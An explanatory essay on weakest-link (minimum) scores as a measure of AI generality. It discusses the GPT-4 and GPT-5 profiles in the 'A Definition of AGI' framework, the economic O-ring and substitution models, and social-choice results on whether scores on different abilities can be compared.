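# The Minimum as a Measure of AI Breadth: Weakest-Link Scores and Their Statistical Hazards

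## Capability profiles and the single numbers made from them

Researchers who want to know how general an AI system is usually test it on several abilities, such as mathematics, reading and interpreting images, and score each one separately. Long lists of scores are hard to compare, so evaluators often reduce each list to one number. This is commonly the average, but some evaluators use the lowest score, called the minimum or weakest-link score, on the view that a system is only as general as its weakest ability. Assessors of rivers and schools used similar rules long before anyone applied them to AI. In AI, the choice matters most in debates about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for a system whose abilities would cover roughly the range of a human mind.

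### Level, breadth and two summaries

A capability dimension is one ability on which evaluators score a system separately. A system's capability profile is the list of its scores, one for each dimension. Level is how high the system scores on one dimension, and breadth is how far its competence extends across them. A chess program has a very high level at chess and almost no breadth.

Take two imaginary systems, each with scores out of 100 on three dimensions.

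| | Mathematics | Reading | Visual processing | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 10 |
| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

For k dimensions with scores s₁, …, sₖ, the arithmetic mean is (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k and the minimum is min(s₁, …, sₖ). The mean is compensatory, which is to say that a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another. System A's mathematics makes up for its poor vision, and the two systems come out level. Under the minimum nothing makes up for anything. If A gained 10 points in mathematics, its mean would rise by about 3 points and its minimum would stay at 10. If it gained the same 10 points in visual processing, the mean would rise by the same amount and the minimum would double. (A family of averages, the power means, fills the space between these two summaries.)

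The minimum depends on both breadth and level. A system that scored 20 on all three dimensions would have an even profile but a minimum of only 20. A low minimum can therefore come from a single gap or from general weakness, and distinguishing them requires looking at the profile.

### True and measured scores

Every score in a profile comes from a finite test, so the measured score can differ from the true score, which is what the system would get on an unlimited number of questions of the same kind. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. If a system has probability p of answering each of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of the proportion correct is √(p(1−p)/n). For a true score of 80% and a test of 100 questions, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so a measured score of 76% or 84% would not be unusual. With 400 questions, the standard error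 would fall to 2 percentage points.

Adding more questions reduces only random error. A wrong answer key, or a test that measures a different ability from the one it is named for, distorts the true score as well as the observed one, and the standard error does not reflect this distortion.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) profiles two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", that is, in both breadth and depth.

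Their dimensions come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built over about a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which people's results rise and fall together. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities and each broad ability into narrow ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), which reuses the GPT scores, the ten domains derive from a list of 16 broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell and touch, and divided long-term memory into storage and retrieval, which an older version of the theory had combined.

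Each of the ten domains counts for 10% of the total. Reasoning tests predict a person's results on other mental tests well, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not assume this is true of AI systems. They describe the equal weights as agnostic about which abilities matter more. The table gives their scores, each out of 10 points.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
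| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to proofreading long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Novel problems that learned routines do not solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in active attention | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without made-up facts | 4 | 4 |
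| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Because the ten domains have equal weights, the total is also the arithmetic mean of their scores when each is written as a percentage (GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for reasoning counts as 70%). Seven domains improved between the two models, by a combined 30 points, which raised the mean from 27% to 57%. The number of domains at zero fell from four to one. Neither model scored anything for long-term memory storage, so the minimum was 0% in both 2023 and 2025 and did not reflect any of the improvement.

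A zero here needs careful interpretation because systems earn most of their points by crossing thresholds. Arithmetic, for instance, is worth 2 points, and a system earns both by scoring above 95% on a set of school word problems, provided it has not memorised the answers. For induction, the testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test, once in words and once in pictures. In each form, a system earns nothing below the human median, 1 point from the median to the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

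Visual reasoning is stricter still. A system gets its 2 points only if it is proficient at every listed skill, scoring more than 80% on each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). GPT-5 got no points, despite a large improvement over its predecessor, GPT-4o, on one of the tests. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark, one of the five, where GPT-4o scored 43.8% and people average 88.9%. A system that scores zero in this framework stayed below the thresholds but may still have a fair amount of ability. The framework also awards only whole points, so a domain score and the minimum can change only in steps of 10 percentage points.

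### Why both models scored zero on memory storage

The memory domain gives 4 points for linking unrelated pieces of information, 3 for remembering the gist of stories, films and events, and 3 for exact recall. In a typical task, the tester gives the system a phone number or a 3,000-word story, then 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and then asks it to recall the material. The tester must ask the questions in a new session and switch off external tools such as internet search. In the same session, a model could look back at the earlier text, and the task would test working memory instead.

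Khoja, one of the paper's authors, and his co-writer Hiscott attributed the result to how developers built these models. Training fixed a model's internal settings, and using the model didn't change them. A long context window, the text a model can take in at once, gave a temporary impression of memory, but every new session began from nothing. They thought this was the only gap they examined that needed a research breakthrough.

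*a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that GPT-5 unsurprisingly gets zero on a memory test that disables external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues made this rule deliberately. They regard long contexts and search tools as "capability contortions", in which a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another, and they want the weakness to be visible. The zero fairly describes the model without its aids, but it is a poor guide to how well a finished product with files and a database would remember its user.

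### How firm the numbers are

The figures in the table are all measured scores, given without standard errors. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, considers the framework a major improvement on narrower leaderboards and notes that evaluators test each system once and score it. Hendrycks and colleagues built the framework as a collection of task descriptions that people can grade by hand, and they accept that graders may arrive at different totals.

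Some later work quotes 58% for GPT-5 instead of 57%. The difference comes from working memory, which scores 5 out of 10 in that work and 4 in the current version of *A Definition of AGI*. The minimum is the same in both cases.

The lack of scores for newer models is a bigger gap in the record. In August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the framework still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* also relies on their original table. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, has tested later systems. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at the top of the centre's text and vision leaderboards, but those leaderboards don't score the ten domains. It is therefore unknown whether a 2026 model would still get zero for memory storage,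 and the zeros in the table are best read as applying only to GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Describing a system and deciding whether it passes

The mean also has faults, and Reynolds particularly criticizes its equal weighting. A system that scores 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage gets 9 points from those two domains. A system that scores 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed also gets 9 points, although being unable to retain anything new seems a much more serious defect than being slow. The minimum uses no weights, but it does not resolve his complaint, because both systems have a minimum of 0%.

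Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can hide a serious gap. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and so has a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the profile along with the score. With ten equally weighted domains, 90% is the highest mean a system can have with a zero in one of them. Above that, a mean of m percent guarantees a minimum of at least 10m − 900 percent. In his article with Hiscott, Khoja gives personal forecasts of when a model will exceed 95%, which would require more than 50% in every domain. At 100% the mean and the minimum agree, because a system needs full marks in every domain to get there. The paper's definition of AGI therefore in effect sets a requirement for every domain, even though its progress score is an average.

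A minimum has two separate uses. It can describe how broad a system is. A minimum of 30%, for example, means that the system scored at least 30% on everything in the profile. It can also be used to decide whether a system meets a required score on every dimension. GPT-5's zero for memory storage is enough to establish that it does not match a well-educated adult in all ten domains. But the zero is an incomplete description of the model, since it leaves out full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

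Both uses can go wrong. A descriptive minimum rests on one score, and the lowest measured score is more likely than the others to be partly the result of bad luck. It may instead come from a broken test, or from one so hard that every current system fails it, and it can change when somebody adds or drops a dimension. Comparing the lowest score with the rest also assumes that 40% in vision means something similar to 40% in mathematics. A pass rule can reject a system that is good enough everywhere, because each extra test adds another chance of an unlucky result, and a single faulty test can lead it to reject every system. It can also pass a system whose real weakness is in an ability that nobody thought to test.

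## The argument that a system is only as general as its weakest ability

The minimum makes sense as a measure of breadth only if one poor ability really does hold back the whole system. The argument that it does has two premises and a conclusion:

1. General competence needs every ability on the list.
2. Strength in one ability cannot replace another.
3. The lowest ability therefore limits overall competence.

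If the first premise is false, a system can do without some abilities, and low scores on them do it no harm. If the second is false, the system needs what the ability provides but can get it some other way. The conclusion is also weaker than it looks, because a weak ability may limit what a system can achieve even though the system's overall competence is well above or below that ability's score.

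### The engine comparison and "coherent sufficiency"

Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to a high-performance engine, with overall intelligence as its horsepower. A defective part reduces an engine's power however good the other parts are. They think several critical parts of current AI systems are highly defective, and that this severely limits the whole. Khoja and Hiscott are a little more cautious and call the full system "arguably only as strong as its weakest link".

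An engine uses all its main parts whenever it runs, but mental tasks draw on abilities more selectively. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves point out that advanced mathematics takes mathematical ability and on-the-spot reasoning, that image recognition takes vision and general knowledge, and that following a film takes hearing, vision and working memory. Each of these uses two or three abilities out of ten. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for memory storage, which could not happen if the weakest ability held back everything the model did. The engine comparison is more plausible for competence over a wide range of tasks, some of which depend on the weak ability.

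Fourati (2025) defends the argument more fully in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. He argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning consistently high competence in all essential faculties, with none so low that it rules out generality. He draws partly on psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, and he infers that abilities reinforce each other. But a common cause, such as good health or schooling, could raise several abilities at once without any of them depending on the rest. He also cites research in which limits on working memory or processing speed held back reasoning and learning. This supports the argument more directly, although it concerns people, and AI systems may not share the pattern.

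Fourati also appeals to research on complex systems, where the weakest component can limit the whole, and to decision theory, which distinguishes rules that allow trade-offs from rules that don't. But decision theory does not establish which kind of rule suits general intelligence.

Sufficiency also differs from the minimum because it sets a level that every ability must reach. Once they all do, further gains in the weakest one don't affect whether the system qualifies. Fourati himself finds the pure minimum too sparse to be practical, because it changes only when the weakest ability improves, and he proposes a softer measure.

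### Does general competence need every ability?

A blind lawyer who reads by touch and by listening would score at or near zero on visual processing, one of the ten domains, so her minimum would be about 0%, the same as GPT-4's. Yet she can learn a new area of law, run a practice and plan a holiday, and few people would say she lacked general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that blindness is often a problem with the eyes. They left out touch and movement because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors. But a test made of pictures cannot easily separate poor vision from poor thinking. Khoja and Hiscott describe the same difficulty in AI. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, top models scored 15 to 40 points better when they received the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. When an engineer enlarged the puzzles in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning,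 without changing their logic, the models did much worse. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is probably in perception and not in reasoning. So a system can score low on an ability because it didn't perceive the test material properly.

Amnesia gives the first premise more support. A person who cannot form lasting memories might still talk, calculate and reason well about a problem in front of them, and might seem unimpaired for an hour. But they would struggle in a job where each week's work builds on the last. The loss affects nearly every activity that outlasts a single session, in AI systems as well as in people. Yet the lawyer and the person with amnesia have about the same minimum, and an employer could not tell from that number alone which of them could follow a case for a year.

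A third case is a system that a company uses only to check written contracts. If it cannot hear, it scores zero for auditory processing, but the ability to hear would not improve any of its checks. GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing and still earned all 3 points for writing. The first premise is false for a job like this.

These cases are part of a broader objection that strict definitions of general intelligence exclude most humans, who are the standard example of it. A definition can be too strict by setting the bar too high or by requiring every ability. For example, asking a system to do anything that any person can do on a computer sets the bar too high, because no individual has the talents of so many specialists. Lowering the bar to the level of an average person with suitable training solves the first problem but not the second, because the blind lawyer would still fail on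 vision.

Hendrycks and colleagues avoid the most extreme version. They look for abilities that well-educated individuals frequently have, and not for the combined skills of all such people. They do accept that a score of 100% describes somebody with mastery across all the tests, which is more than a college degree implies. They could add that they are setting a target for machines, not grading people. That is a reasonable defence of their definition of AGI, but it does less for the minimum as a measure of breadth. A measure that puts the lawyer level with a pocket calculator does not track breadth in humans, and its supporters would need to explain why it should work better for machines. (How many people would clear a bar on every ability depends partly on how closely the abilities go together.)

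### When a workaround counts as an ability

People often find ways around a missing ability. Someone with amnesia may keep a notebook, and the lawyer may use software that reads documents aloud. AI developers similarly make up for a model's lack of lasting memory by putting entire codebases or records of earlier work into a long context window. To reduce made-up facts, they connect the model to a search tool, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

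These are the "capability contortions" that Hendrycks and colleagues want evaluators to see through. They argue that long contexts are inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fail when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated information. To see how the amount of reading can grow, suppose that each working day adds 10,000 words to the record and the model rereads the whole record once a day. On day 100 it reads 1 million words, bringing the total to 50.5 million words read to take in 1 million words of new material.

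Hendrycks and colleagues have a different complaint about search. They think it hides the model's inability to reliably recall what it learned in training and its lack of an updatable memory of its own experience. They do not think looking things up can replace the memory a system needs for real learning, even if developers point the search tool at private documents.

Critics can reply that a workaround that succeeds is a capability. If an assistant remembers a client's preferences, the client has little reason to care whether it keeps them in a file or in its internal settings. Workarounds are also hard to distinguish from abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that proper long-term memory might be a module added to the model that continually adjusts its settings. A database is also an addition to the model, and a user might not notice the difference between the two.

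Experiments could settle part of this disagreement. Hendrycks and colleagues argue in their discussion that the workarounds are brittle, but they report no test there comparing a workaround with built-in memory. Testers could give a system a set of facts and preferences and check its recall after a day, a week and three months of other work, recording the cost of each answer. Steady recall at a steady cost would support the critics, while a collapse in recall once the record outgrew the context window would support Hendrycks and colleagues.

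Testers could also strain the ability that compensates for the weak one. If a system uses a long context in place of memory, filling that context with a demanding new task should impair its recall of last week's conversation. A separate memory should be less affected. Testers could also check whether the system learns from what it has stored, since it might save every correction in a file and still repeat the mistake because it never checked the file. The framework's memory tasks include applying a user's corrections without a reminder and carrying out a procedure learned earlier.

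The answer may depend on how long the task lasts. A long context could be adequate for an hour's work but useless for a project of several months, in which case the second premise would be false for the short task and true for the long one. Khoja and Hiscott's criticism is limited to periods of weeks or months.

### Weak links in economics

Economists have studied a similar problem in production, and their formulas show when the minimum follows from the premises and when it does not. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) takes its example from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because the launch temperature made one of them, the O-rings, malfunction.

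Kremer models a production process with n tasks and one worker for each. A worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that can be expected to survive that worker's task. A q of 0.95 might describe somebody who does the job perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise makes the product worthless. Workers make mistakes independently of each other. Expected output is then

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

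where k is capital, α determines how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Quantity cannot replace quality in this model, so a restaurant cannot use two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

Both premises hold here. Every task is necessary, since a single q of zero reduces output to zero, however high the others are. But output depends on the product of the qualities rather than on the lowest one. For ten tasks, the product is about 0.60 if each has a quality of 0.95 and about 0.35 if each has a quality of 0.90. The minimum would be 0.95 and 0.90 respectively, so it would miss most of the combined effect of small faults. Raising any one q by a tenth of its value raises output by a tenth, whether or not that task is the weakest.

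Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied the idea of weak links to AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula in which the degree of substitution can vary. In its simplest form, total output Y depends on the output of each task, Y₁ to Yₙ, as follows:

Y = (Y₁^r + … + Yₙ^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Even if all other tasks had unlimited output, the total could not exceed the weakest task's output. As σ falls toward zero, the formula approaches the minimum.

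Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They rely partly on studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other, including a meta-analysis with a mean estimate of 0.3 and two other papers with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ. They also note that the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% in the dot-com years to 3.0%, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Their model predicts this when a plentiful input cannot easily replace scarce ones.

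Jones and Tonetti's simulations show how much a few unautomated tasks can matter. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060, but only after the last weak links are automated. These results are speculative. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary, and they estimated past automation by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement".

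Jones's essay for a wider audience, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), gives the example of a computer that can invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) stresses that Jones combines very rapid progress in AI with only a modest effect on growth in the medium term. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, a 2025 paper by a different economist, B. Jones, similarly argues that bottlenecks may limit growth even if AI automates research and development.

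Other writers doubt the constraint is so tight. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

An elasticity between capital and labour does not measure how far good reading can make up for poor vision, so the figure of 0.3 does not carry over directly to an AI profile. The structure of the economic model is more useful, because in it different tasks depend on each other, while machines and people are perfect substitutes within a single task. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new procedures for old tasks, such as tilling by hand, then with an ox and plough, and then with a GPS-guided tractor. Remembering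 a client could likewise be an essential task, and keeping a file one procedure for doing it. A critic of the "contortions" argument can therefore accept that every ability is necessary and still deny that the AI model has to supply each one unaided.

### A worked example

Of the two imaginary systems in the previous section, System A scored 90 in mathematics, 80 in reading and 10 in visual processing, and System B scored 60 in each. Suppose these scores are amounts of usable work per day, so that A produces 90 calculations, 80 pages of text and 10 diagrams.

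In the first case, a customer wants reports that each contain exactly one calculation, one page and one diagram, so the three tasks are perfect complements. The minimum is the right summary here because System A can complete only 10 reports a day, and its other 80 calculations and 70 pages go unused.

In the second case, the customer will accept fewer diagrams if there is more text and calculation to explain the material. The tasks are now partial substitutes. The full version of Jones and Tonetti's formula gives each task a weight. With equal weights of one third and σ at 0.5, r is −1, and the value of A's work is

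3 / (1/90 + 1/80 + 1/10) ≈ 24.3

The table compares both cases with Kremer's rule, for which the scores become qualities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 and capital plays no part.

| Rule | System A | A with 10 more in mathematics | A with 10 more in visual processing | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (the minimum) | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Partial substitutes (σ = 0.5) | 24.3 | 24.5 | 40.8 | 60 |
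| Product of qualities, in percent | 7.2 | 8.0 | 14.4 | 21.6 |

The overall score equals the minimum only when abilities are perfect complements. Under the other two rules, better mathematics helps System A at least slightly, but under all three, improving its visual processing would help far more.

The weakest task still sets a limit in the second case. If A's scores for calculations and text rose without limit, the value of its work would approach 30 but never pass it. This ceiling is three times A's lowest score because the formula now averages over three tasks. With σ at 0.3, the value would be 15.9 and the ceiling 16.0, so further gains in calculations and text would add almost nothing. Above a σ of 1 there is no ceiling. The lowest ability therefore limits the whole over a wide range of cases, but the claim that overall competence equals the lowest score requires the tasks to be perfect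 complements.

### The abilities a task needs

Tasks need different abilities, so whether the minimum is the right summary depends on the use. Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of abilities working together, which make it possible to take a separate minimum for each kind of task. The table shows these minimums for GPT-5, using its scores out of 10.

| Task | Abilities it needs, with GPT-5's scores | Lowest |
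|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | Mathematics 10, on-the-spot reasoning 7 | 7 |
| Working out what other people believe | On-the-spot reasoning 7, general knowledge 9 | 7 |
| Recognising images | Visual processing 4, general knowledge 9 | 4 |
| Understanding a film | Auditory processing 6, visual processing 4, working memory 4 | 4 |

The overall minimum of 0 would be a poor guide to any of these tasks. Even the narrower minimum can be too low, because a domain score covers several skills and a task may need only some of them. GPT-5 scored only 7 for reasoning, but it lost those points on induction and on adapting to unstated rules. It earned full marks for working out what other people believe.

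The overall minimum is the right number to check when a claim requires every ability, as the definition of AGI does. A company that wants an AI to check contracts should instead look at the lowest score among the abilities that task requires. If it wants an assistant that will work with the same clients for a year, it should also consider memory storage and any file or database the assistant will be able to use.

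A system with a minimum of zero could still be dangerous, because it could carry out a sophisticated cyberattack that did not need the missing ability. Jones warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while bringing its risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. His example is an AI with superhuman skill in software engineering, which a criminal could use to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise expect that AI capable of sophisticated cyberattacks could arrive before AGI.

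## Whether scores on different abilities can be compared

To find the lowest score in a profile, an evaluator has to compare scores on different abilities. Those scores come from different tests, which may not be equally hard.

Suppose a system scores 60% on a mathematics test and 70% on a vision test, while people average 40% and 90% on the same tests. By percent correct, mathematics is the system's weaker ability. Relative to people, it is vision, because the system scores 20 points above the human average in mathematics and 20 points below it in vision. A developer who wanted to raise the minimum would work on mathematics if scores were measured by percent correct, but on vision if they were measured relative to people.

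A percentage score depends on the questions as well as the system. If the testers replaced the hardest mathematics questions with easy ones, the mathematics score might rise to 80%. Vision would then be weakest by percent correct too, even though the system had not changed.

### What each summary needs

Economists approach this problem by asking which changes of scale leave a ranking unchanged. Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, treats a requirement that a ranking stay the same under certain changes of scale as a limit on the information the ranking can use. It cannot depend on anything those changes would alter.

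In the example from the earlier sections, system A scores 90 in mathematics, 80 in reading and 10 in visual processing, and system B scores 60 in each. The table summarizes both systems in three ways under different scales. The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product.

| Change of scale | Minimum: A, B | Arithmetic mean: A, B | Geometric mean: A, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 60 | 60, 60 | 41.6, 60 |
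| Square every score and divide by 100 | 1, 36 | 48.7, 36 | 17.3, 36 |
| Multiply visual scores by 10 | 80, 60 | 90, 240 | 89.6, 129.3 |
| Add 60 to visual scores | 70, 60 | 80, 80 | 79.6, 75.6 |

Squaring the scores on all three dimensions breaks the tie between the arithmetic means, but B keeps the higher minimum. Applying the same increasing function f to every dimension never changes which system has the higher minimum. The lowest score in a list of scores x stays the lowest, so min f(x) = f(min x), and because f is increasing, the higher of two minimums stays higher.

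Rescaling the scores for a single ability can change which system has the higher minimum. If the testers marked only vision out of 1,000, A's vision score would become 100, its minimum would become 80, and it would overtake B. Ranking systems by their minimum therefore requires comparable levels, meaning that an evaluator can tell whether a given score in vision represents a higher or lower level of ability than a given score in mathematics.

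Comparing arithmetic means requires comparable units, so that one more point is worth the same on every dimension, but it does not require a common starting point. Adding 60 to every visual score raises both means by 20, so they remain tied, but it reverses the order of the minimums.

The geometric mean can do without comparable units. Multiplying visual scores by 10 multiplies both systems' products by 10, and the factor cancels when an evaluator compares them. Adding 60 does not cancel, and it puts A ahead. The geometric mean therefore needs a true zero on each dimension, a score that means none of the ability at all. Percent correct does not always have one. On a test with four answers per question, a system that guesses every time gets about 25%. (A score of zero also makes the whole geometric mean zero, which causes problems of its own.)

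### Results from social choice theory

The general results come from social choice theory, in which economists study how to rank states of society by the welfare of the people in them. Here, dimensions take the place of people, and AI systems take the place of states of society. The fit is imperfect because the theorems allow scores of any size, while test scores usually range from 0 to 100.

d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, proved that ranking by the sum, which is the same as ranking by the arithmetic mean, is the only method that meets four conditions:

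- The ranking of two systems depends only on those two systems' scores.
- A system that is better on one dimension and no worse on the others ranks higher.
- All dimensions count alike.
- The ranking stays the same if each dimension's zero point moves separately, or if the unit changes for all dimensions together.

The main step in the proof shows that two systems with the same total must tie. Suppose A's scores are 10, 80 and 90, and B's are 60, 60 and 60. Each system's scores can be put in any order, because all dimensions count alike. Moving a dimension's zero point doesn't change the ranking either, so we can subtract the smaller of the two scores in each position from both systems. That leaves A with 0, 20, 30 and B with 50, 0, 0. If we sort each system's scores from lowest to highest and subtract again, A has 0, 20, 0 and B has 0, 0, 20. After one more round both have only zeros, so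 they tie, which means they also tied at the start. If one system has a higher total, the second condition puts it ahead.

When only levels are comparable, the ranking must follow the score at one fixed position, such as the lowest, the middle or the highest, according to a theorem reviewed in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004). The theorem also assumes that all dimensions count alike, that a gain on every dimension is an improvement, and that tiny changes in scores do not cause jumps in the ranking. The idea is that accepting a small loss on one dimension for a large gain on another requires comparing their sizes. Stretching the scale in the same way for every dimension can make the large gain small and the small loss large, so the ranking cannot depend on those sizes.

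Keeping the same rankings under a common rescaling is therefore a weak argument for the minimum. The middle score keeps its rankings too, and it puts A ahead of B by 80 to 60. In *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, a survey that includes his own results from 1980, Roberts (2006) explains that economists arrive at the minimum by adding a fairness condition, under which worse-off people count at least as much as better-off ones. Abilities have no claim to fair treatment, so the reason to favour an AI's lowest score has to come from the weak-link argument instead.

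d'Aspremont and Gevers work with a version of the minimum that breaks ties by looking at the next-lowest score, and so on up the list. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have a minimum of zero, but GPT-4's second-lowest score is also 0 and GPT-5's is 3, so this version ranks GPT-5 higher. d'Aspremont and Gevers found that the only conflict between this rule and the sum, among the conditions they considered, concerned which changes of scale the ranking must survive.

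Blackorby and Bossert give a version of the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem that applies when neither the levels nor the units of scores can be compared across abilities. In that case, the only continuous rules that reward a system for improving on every ability at once are those that use one ability and ignore the rest, such as ranking all systems by mathematics. The geometric mean avoids this result only because a true zero supplies extra information.

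### Pollution and the choice of units

People who build environmental indices have the same difficulty, because they combine quantities with no natural common unit. Ebert and Welsch (2004) applied the social choice approach to these indices in *Meaningful environmental indices*. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* illustrates the problem with Dutch figures for 1980 and 1985. Sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotonnes. The arithmetic mean of the two numbers fell from 258 to 255, so overall pollution seems to have decreased.

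Phosphorus over-fertilises soil and water, and 1 kilotonne has about the same effect as 10 kilotonnes of nitrogen. If the evaluator converts the phosphorus figures to equivalent amounts of nitrogen, they become 3,060 and 3,100, and the mean rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls on either scale, from 253.5 to 249.0 in phosphorus and from 801.6 to 787.4 in nitrogen.

A worst-of rule would do no better than the arithmetic mean, because its result would also depend on the choice of units. The worst pollution figure is the highest, which is phosphorus, and it rose from 306 to 310. If sulphur dioxide were measured in grams per hectare, it would be the highest instead, and it fell from 210,000 to 200,000.

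Even the geometric mean fails when one of the quantities has no fixed zero. Some water quality indices combine pollutant loads with temperature, but zero degrees is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit. Welsch concludes that no index can combine the two meaningfully.

### Why a zero-to-one scale is not enough

AI evaluation scores usually run from 0% to 100%, or from zero to one, so they appear to share a unit. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that this resemblance is superficial. He calls scores commensurable if differences on them have a common interpretation, so that adding them makes sense. Putting a legal score and a quantitative score on a scale from zero to one does not make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement in both. On a legal test it might mean a few more familiar questions answered correctly, and on a quantitative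 test a new type of problem solved.

Reynolds points out that scores with different amounts of variation can contribute unequally to a total even when their weights are equal. The ten domains in *A Definition of AGI* all have the same weight, but reasoning, mathematics and auditory processing accounted for 19 of the 30 points separating GPT-5 from GPT-4, while speed accounted for none.

His argument concerns differences between scores, so it applies most directly to the mean. The minimum does not add scores together, so it does not depend on whether improvements in different abilities are equal. But taking the minimum still requires comparing levels, and a shared range does not make those comparable either, as the mathematics and vision example shows.

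Reynolds separates the question of whether one score may offset another from the question of whether the scores can be compared, and choosing the minimum settles only the first. He also describes an imaginary law firm that doesn't need a common scale. The firm requires evidence that fewer than 3% of reviewed memos contain a serious defect, allows no citations that lead nowhere, and records the lawyers' time in minutes. It judges each measure by its own standard, so it never has to decide whether a defect rate is "lower" than a number of minutes, but it does have to justify each standard.

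### Four common scales

To compare abilities and find the lowest score, evaluators need a scale on which a given score means the same thing for every ability. Four candidates are percent correct, the ratio to a human average, the human percentile and estimated latent ability. The next table adds invented scores for reading and hearing to the mathematics and vision example, and the weakest ability is different on every scale.

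| Scale | Mathematics | Vision | Reading | Hearing | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System, percent correct | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | Mathematics |
| Average person, percent correct | 40 | 90 | 88 | 99 | |
| Ratio of system to average person | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 | Vision |
| Percentage of people who score lower than the system | 85 | 10 | 2 | 5 | Reading |
| Latent ability, relative to the average person | +0.81 | −1.35 | −0.61 | −2.40 | Hearing |

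Percent correct is the easiest to calculate, but it treats all the tests as equally hard. The ratio adjusts for difficulty by dividing by what people score, but it doesn't account for how much people's scores vary, as the percentile does. In this example, the system's reading score is only 8 points below average, but nearly everyone scores close to the average, so it ranks behind 98% of people. Vision scores vary more, so the system ranks higher there despite a larger shortfall.

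Latent ability is ability that testers cannot observe directly and have to estimate from right and wrong answers. The table uses a simple model in which all questions within a test are equally hard and ability rises with the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. In hearing, the system's odds are 9 to 1 and the average person's are 99 to 1, an elevenfold gap. In vision, the gap is less than fourfold. In this model, the step from 90% to 99% is large because it removes nine tenths of the errors. Testers could also measure each gap against the spread of human ability on that dimension, which might change the order again.

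Moving from percent correct to any of the other scales changes each dimension by a different amount, so a different dimension can become the lowest. Changing the comparison group can have the same effect. If the group were mathematics students who averaged 80% in mathematics and 90% in vision, the system's ratios would be 0.75 and 0.78, and mathematics would be weakest again.

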